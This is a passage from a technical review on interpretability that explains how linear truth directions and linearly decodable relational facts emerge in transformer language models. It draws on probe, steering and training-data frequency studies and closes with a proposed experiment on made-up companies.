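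In the earlier examples, non-linear steps usually distorted existing directions, but here a non-linear step, normalisation, creates one. The theorem does not rule out other non-linear steps doing the same, such as an MLP or attention weights that depend on the tokens.

The other explanations based on word statistics and the softmax don't cover this case either. A table of word co-occurrences has no row for truth, because truth is never a token. No pair of tokens has log-odds that correspond to truth, because the token that becomes less likely after a false statement depends on the next subject.

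### Facts first, truth later

A further theorem shows how gradient descent can produce the cancelling structure in a version of the model without position markers. Training takes three large steps, two on predicting the first attribute and one on predicting the second. The first step stores the facts. The later steps make use of the normalisation. The logit of "Paris" is its coordinate divided by the length of the whole vector, so training can raise it by shrinking the other coordinates, and the model therefore learns to subtract "France" when "France" is in the input.

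False sequences contribute almost nothing to these steps, and the structure appears even at ρ = 1, when every training sequence is true. In the simplest network, the truth code arises because training makes the vectors for true sequences short, so it does not depend on the co-occurrence hypothesis.

The result changes when the embeddings and attention are trained too. At ρ = 1, every statement is true, so a network can ignore the first subject without predicting any worse. Such networks learn to attend only to the second subject, and no truth code appears. A code appeared at every lower value of ρ that the researchers tried, up to 0.999, though it took longer at higher values.

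The main experiment used 512 subjects, 256 dimensions and ρ = 0.99. Within about 1,000 batches, the network had memorised the facts and predicted the correct second attribute with probability near 1, even after a false statement. The linear code appeared abruptly at around 7,500 batches, when the network had seen about a million sequences, roughly 10,000 of them false. At about the same time, the probability it gave the correct attribute after a false statement began to fall.

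The trained network also resembled the simple one internally. Along the main direction of variation, a subject's embedding was roughly the negative of its attribute's, so the two cancelled when averaged. Before normalisation, a probe did no better than always guessing the more common class, and it succeeded only after normalisation.

How well the code worked depended on the network's size. Ravfogel and colleagues measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a probe scores a random true sequence above a random false one. Chance is 0.5. At the second subject, the final values were:

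| Facts | 32 dimensions | 64 dimensions | 128 dimensions | 256 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 4,096 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

At the first attribute, the AUC never exceeded 0.62, because a one-layer network can compare the first two tokens later, at the second subject. In four of five runs with three layers, the network instead computed the truth bit at the first attribute and copied it to the second subject.

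### From four tokens to sentences

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained small transformers with MLPs on sentences from CounterFact, a collection of simple facts, such as where a person works or which language they speak. They made false versions by substituting another attribute of the same kind, and paired sentences so that both were true or both were false. The models again memorised quickly, then developed a linear code and made less confident predictions after false sentences. By the end of training, a probe on the last layer could separate true from false almost perfectly.

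These runs show that the effect persists with ordinary wording and a more realistic architecture. They do not test whether real text has the required correlation, because the researchers built that correlation into the data. A control could pair the sentences at random, so that the truth of one gives no information about the other. If the hypothesis is right, the code at the second subject should then weaken or disappear.

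The researchers tested LLaMA-3-8B, which had learned from ordinary text. The correct answer to a question about which language a person speaks was about 4.6 times less likely after two false sentences of this kind than after two true ones. A linear classifier separated true from false sentences with over 95 per cent accuracy in all the middle and late layers. The researchers subtracted the average layer 11 activation for false sentences from the average for true ones, and added three times the difference to the activations. This tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences.

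Both results fit the hypothesis, but the drop after false sentences would also occur if the model were continuing a pattern of wrong answers. Neither test shows that the direction arose through cancellation.

Saved checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B give a more direct view of how the code develops during training. For each one, Ravfogel and colleagues measured how many facts the model could complete, how much more spread out its predictions were after false context (the difference in entropy), and how well a probe could tell true context from false:

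| Training step | Facts completed | Extra entropy after false context | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.219 | 0.59 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.355 | 0.75 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.419 | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.518 | 0.83 |

The two phases overlap much more than in the small networks, perhaps because new facts keep appearing throughout a large model's training. More importantly, the researchers found no evidence that normalisation creates the signal in Pythia, where it emerges gradually over many layers. They present cancellation followed by normalisation as one possible mechanism, and probably not the only one.

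The ability to tell truth from falsehood also does not always improve steadily during training. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) gave models examples of obviously true and obviously false claims, then tested them on surprising truths and common misconceptions. Performance did not rise consistently, because the models sometimes labeled claims by how true they sounded.

### Matching a fact and being true

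Each network learned only one relation at a time, so the experiments do not explain why capitals, birthplaces and sums might share a direction. In larger models they share it only partly. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports truth directions ranging from general to domain-specific. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, compared a single direction with a full linear probe in the small language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. On 45 pairs of well-known facts, the AUC was 0.94 for the direction and 0.99 for the probe. On a mixture of two varied datasets, the AUC fell to 0.64 for the direction and 0.84 for the probe.

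The cancellation mechanism detects whether an attribute matches its subject, which is the same as truth only in affirmative statements. In "Paris is not the capital of France", the match makes the statement false. A detector of matches should therefore score true negated statements as false and false ones as true, and Vicidomini found this pattern. A direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUC of 0.98 on other affirmative statements but 0.08 on negated ones. However, a direction fitted to both kinds had an AUC of 0.95 on the negated statements, so Qwen must represent more than whether the attribute matches the subject.

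In the toy data, false attributes are also random, whereas real misconceptions are often consistent. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained transformers on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, an 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 59 per cent of the total probability of the candidate solutions. A model that only reproduced the training frequencies would give it 50 per cent. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, the trained model gave the correct solution 49 per cent. These tests measured outputs rather than internal directions, but they suggest that the toy model's account of truth may not extend to false beliefs that a text repeats consistently.

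Finally, the hypothesis treats truth as a property of the surrounding text, so the direction should be sensitive to context. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found such sensitivity in Google's Gemma 3. They fitted a direction that separated factual from non-factual answers, then replayed a conversation in which a chatbot discussed its own consciousness. Answers to questions on that topic switched sides along the direction, while answers to basic science questions mostly did not. If the model used a single truth bit for the whole text, both sets of answers would have moved.

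## Which facts and concepts become linearly readable

A language model can recall two kinds of fact correctly even when a linear formula can read only one of them from its internal representations. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports an example in GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. GPT-J named the right chief executive for 69 companies, but a linear approximation of its computation gave the same answers less than 6 per cent of the time. The same kind of approximation works well for the capitals of countries. The softmax, the linear readers and the optimiser were the same for both relations, so none of these alone can explain the difference.

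### A linear map from subject to object

In "The capital of France is Paris", France is the subject and Paris is the object. Let *s* be the activation at the last token of the subject, partway through the network, and let *o* be the final activation, from which the model predicts the first token of the object. The layers in between contain many non-linear steps. For each relation, Hernandez and colleagues replaced all of these layers with one formula:

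*o* ≈ β*Ws* + *b*.

The matrix *W* gives how much each entry of *o* changes when each entry of *s* changes slightly, averaged over eight example subjects. The vector *b* is the average of *o* − *Ws*. The number β corrects for the tendency of *W* to underestimate how far *o* moves.

If the formula holds, the logit of "Paris" is a weighted sum of the entries of *s* plus a constant, apart from the effect of the final normalisation. Each possible answer then has its own direction in the subject's activation.

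A relation can meet this standard without the parallelism that word analogies need. Suppose *s* is (1, 0) for France and (0, 1) for Japan, while *o* is (0, 1) for Paris and (1, 0) for Tokyo. A matrix that swaps the two coordinates gives both capitals exactly. But the step from country to capital is (−1, 1) for France and (1, −1) for Japan. These point in opposite directions, so the parallelism is −1. Hernandez and colleagues found that a fixed displacement reproduced the model's answers less well than a matrix did.

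They judged each map by its faithfulness and its causality. Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the map and the full model rank the same token first. Causality is the share of attempts in which the map can be used to change the model's answer. To make the model answer "Tokyo" for France, they would add

Δ*s* = *W*⁻¹(*o*(Tokyo) − *o*(Paris))

to *s* and check whether "Tokyo" becomes the top prediction. In the example with swapped coordinates, Δ*s* is (−1, 1), which turns France's vector into Japan's. For real models they used an approximate inverse that keeps only the strongest directions of *W*, because a full inverse would let the weak ones swamp the result.

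Linear maps achieved faithfulness above 60 per cent for almost half of the 47 relations, tested only on facts that GPT-J got right. Maps that started from the subject's initial embedding did much worse, so the early layers have to add facts about the subject to its activation before a linear map can extract them.

### Counting names in the training data

Text mentions Paris together with France far more often than it mentions most chief executives together with their companies. Jack Merullo and colleagues tested in 2025 whether this matters, in what Lee and colleagues list as the only empirical analysis of when linear representations occur. They studied GPT-J and two sizes of OLMo, whose training data are public, and counted how often the subject and object of each fact occurred together. Relations with higher counts had better linear maps, and this was true throughout pretraining. Linear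 maps consistently formed above a certain count:

| Model | Times that subject and object occur together |
|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 1,000 |
| GPT-J (6B) | 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | 4,000 |

The timing of these occurrences during training did not matter. Some relations below the threshold also had linear maps, so a high count is closer to a sufficient condition than a necessary one. The smaller OLMo model needed about four times as many occurrences as the larger one, as we would expect if features compete for limited space.

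Merullo and colleagues also trained a regression to estimate how often a term had occurred in the training data from how linear its representation was. The regression had low error even on a different model trained on different data, so the link between frequency and linearity is not specific to one dataset.

### Knowing a fact and storing it linearly

The linear maps also tended to be better for relations that the model answered questions about more accurately. Models recall common facts better, so frequency could produce a linear format simply by helping the model learn a fact, or it could affect the format separately. GPT-J could name the 69 chief executives but the linear map still failed, which is evidence against the first explanation.

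A correlation across relations cannot rule out other causes. For example, countries rarely change their capitals, but a company may have had several chief executives, so its name appears in text with several answers. To separate the effect of frequency from such differences, experimenters would have to control how often each fact appears in the training data.

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, compared frequency with other predictors in a newer model, OLMo-3-7B. They measured faithfulness for 28 relations, including these:

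| Relation | Average number of subjects per answer | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| landmark and continent | 189.4 | 92% |
| person and native language | 30.6 | 92% |
| country and capital | 1.0 | 88% |
| company and headquarters | 4.1 | 54% |
| country and currency | 1.3 | 40% |
| person and father | 1.0 | 7% |
| company and chief executive | 1.0 | 5% |

Across 28 relations, faithfulness had a rank correlation of 0.46 with the number of training documents that mention both subject and object, 0.57 with the frequency of the object alone, and 0.14 with the frequency of the subject alone. With so few relations, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.46 is roughly 0.1 to 0.7, so these figures cannot establish whether joint mentions or object frequency matters more. The document counts are also crude, because they include documents in which the two names are pages apart and miss alternative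 spellings.

In a smaller comparison, Rohweder and colleagues tested the linear map for capitals on 22 countries whose capitals the model knew. The map reproduced 7 of the 9 capitals from the original dataset, but only 5 of the 13 for countries they had added, which appear less often in text. Because every test used the same relation, the type of relation can't explain the difference, but 22 countries are too few to establish that frequency does.

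### What a name already brings to mind

Rohweder and colleagues found a better predictor of faithfulness than any of the counts. They put each subject into the neutral phrase "… is known for" and made a linear approximation of the model's next output, without using the relation or its answers. They then checked how highly this approximation ranked the model's answer when prompted with the relation. Across seven models, the correlation between a relation's typical rank and its faithfulness ranged from 0.43 to 0.74.

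They conclude that whether a fact is linearly readable depends largely on how readily the subject's activation evokes the answer, and less on the relation. When the model wrote freely about a subject, it mentioned the country for 96 per cent of cities but the father for only 11 per cent of people.

For the same 22 countries, none of which has its capital as its largest city, the map for capitals gave the right answer 12 times. Rohweder and colleagues then replaced its *Ws* term with the one from the map for largest cities, but kept the constant for capitals. The hybrid still named 12 capitals, while the constant alone named none. For largest cities, the equivalent swap reduced the number of correct answers from 12 to 8. These results suggest that the two maps extract much the same information from the country's activation, and that the constant plays a large part in selecting which city is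 named.

The predictor and the map it predicts are both linear approximations of the same network, so both may fail on subjects around which the network is strongly non-linear. The predictor is also sensitive to wording. In Qwen3 8B, putting a line break before the phrase raised the correlation from 0.34 to 0.66. For that model and GPT-J, applying the unembedding directly to the subject's activation predicted faithfulness better than the predictor did.

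A high faithfulness score can also overstate how much information the map recovers, because it counts only the first token of the answer. When asked where 91 people had studied, the model began its answer with "University" for 54 of them, and a map can match that token without identifying the university. Two relations about years initially scored 100 per cent because the model and the map both predicted a blank space. After the space was moved into the prompt, the scores were 74 and 79 per cent.

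### Common and useful directions

*Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations* (2026) gives a theory in which training on next-token cross-entropy favours directions that are both common in the data and useful for prediction. Usefulness matters because a common feature may do little to help predict the next token. The theory assumes a fixed dictionary of interactions, which are features that depend jointly on several parts of the input, and an activation with too few dimensions to hold them all. In the simplest case, where the features are orthogonal, each feature's priority is how common it is multiplied by how useful it is.

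A short calculation shows how such a product can arise. Suppose that a feature has strength *z*, with mean 0 and variance *v*, and that it adds *z* times a fixed list of numbers to the logits, one number per token. If the activation has no room for the feature, the logits lose this contribution. For small changes, the cross-entropy then rises by about ½*z*²*u*, where *u* is the variance of the numbers in the list when we draw tokens from the model's predictions. If *u* is about the same in every context, the average cost of dropping the feature is

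½*vu*.

A feature that adds the same amount to every logit has a *u* of 0, because the softmax ignores such a change. For a feature that is present with probability *q* and absent otherwise, *v* is *q*(1 − *q*). With invented values for three features, we get:

| Feature | How often present | Commonness *v* | Usefulness *u* | Product | Cost of dropping it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the subject is plural | 40% | 0.24 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
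| the passage is about chess | 1% | 0.0099 | 2 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| the sentence so far has an even number of words | 50% | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.0025 |

If the model has room for only one feature, it should keep the plural feature, although the chess feature is four times as useful when it comes up. If it has room for two, it should keep both of these and drop the feature for an even number of words, although that feature is the most common of the three.

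The increases in loss from dropping individual features can be added together only if the features are uncorrelated and affect the predictions separately. Suppose two features have a correlation of 0.8, a variance of 1 each and separate effects with *u* = 1. Keeping only the first and using it to estimate the second raises the loss by 0.18, while keeping only their sum raises it by 0.10, so the best single direction combines the two. A probe could read either feature fairly well from this direction but could not tell them apart.

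The general version of the law therefore describes a subspace rather than individual named features. It uses whitened features, which are mixed and rescaled until they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The resulting subspace does not depend on how we describe the features. If we described the last example using the sum and difference of the two features, the model would still keep the same direction.

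The calculation assumes that features contribute linearly to the logits. It can therefore explain which features get a direction when there are too few dimensions for all of them, but not why features need directions at all. That explanation has to come from the softmax or another component that reads features linearly.

*Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations* reports tests on synthetic data, on transformers trained for the purpose and on pretrained language models. In all three, the directions that the theory singles out became the most linearly readable. In the controlled settings, steering along them also had the largest effect on the intended behaviour and the smallest on anything else, but the evidence from pretrained models covers only readability.

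### Equal counts, unequal usefulness

The product law fits part of the frequency evidence. Among equally useful facts, the more common ones should be easier to read, and a wider network should have room for rarer ones, as the thresholds for the two sizes of OLMo suggest. But under the law, a feature's rank depends on its share of the text, while Merullo and colleagues found a threshold in the number of occurrences. A fact that appears a thousand times in the first tenth of training has ten times as large a share of the text seen so far as one that appears a thousand times over the whole run. A threshold that stays at the same count despite this difference may reflect how long a fact takes to learn more than how a fully trained model divides its space.

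It is also unclear what the law should count. A direction for "speaks French" is useful for every French speaker, but a direction for one chief executive's name is useful for only one company. That could be why native languages are so linearly readable in OLMo-3-7B. Capitals are almost as readable even though each belongs to only one country, possibly because text mentions most countries often.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by training models on text about made-up companies and their chief executives. In some documents, the company's name would come first and the model would have to recall the executive. In others, the executive's name would appear shortly beforehand, so that the model could copy it and would gain almost nothing from having stored the fact. Three groups of companies would be enough:

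| Group | Documents naming both | Documents that require recall | If the count decides | If the product decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 2,000 | more linear | more linear |
| B | 2,000 | 200 | more linear | less linear |
| C | 200 | 200 | less linear | less linear |

Group B would resemble A if linear readability depends only on how often the names occur together, and C if it also depends on usefulness. The comparison should include only facts that the model gets right, so that differences in accuracy don't confound the result. Repeating the experiment at several widths would also test the role of the bottleneck, since any gap between A and B caused by competition for space should shrink as the activations gain dimensions.
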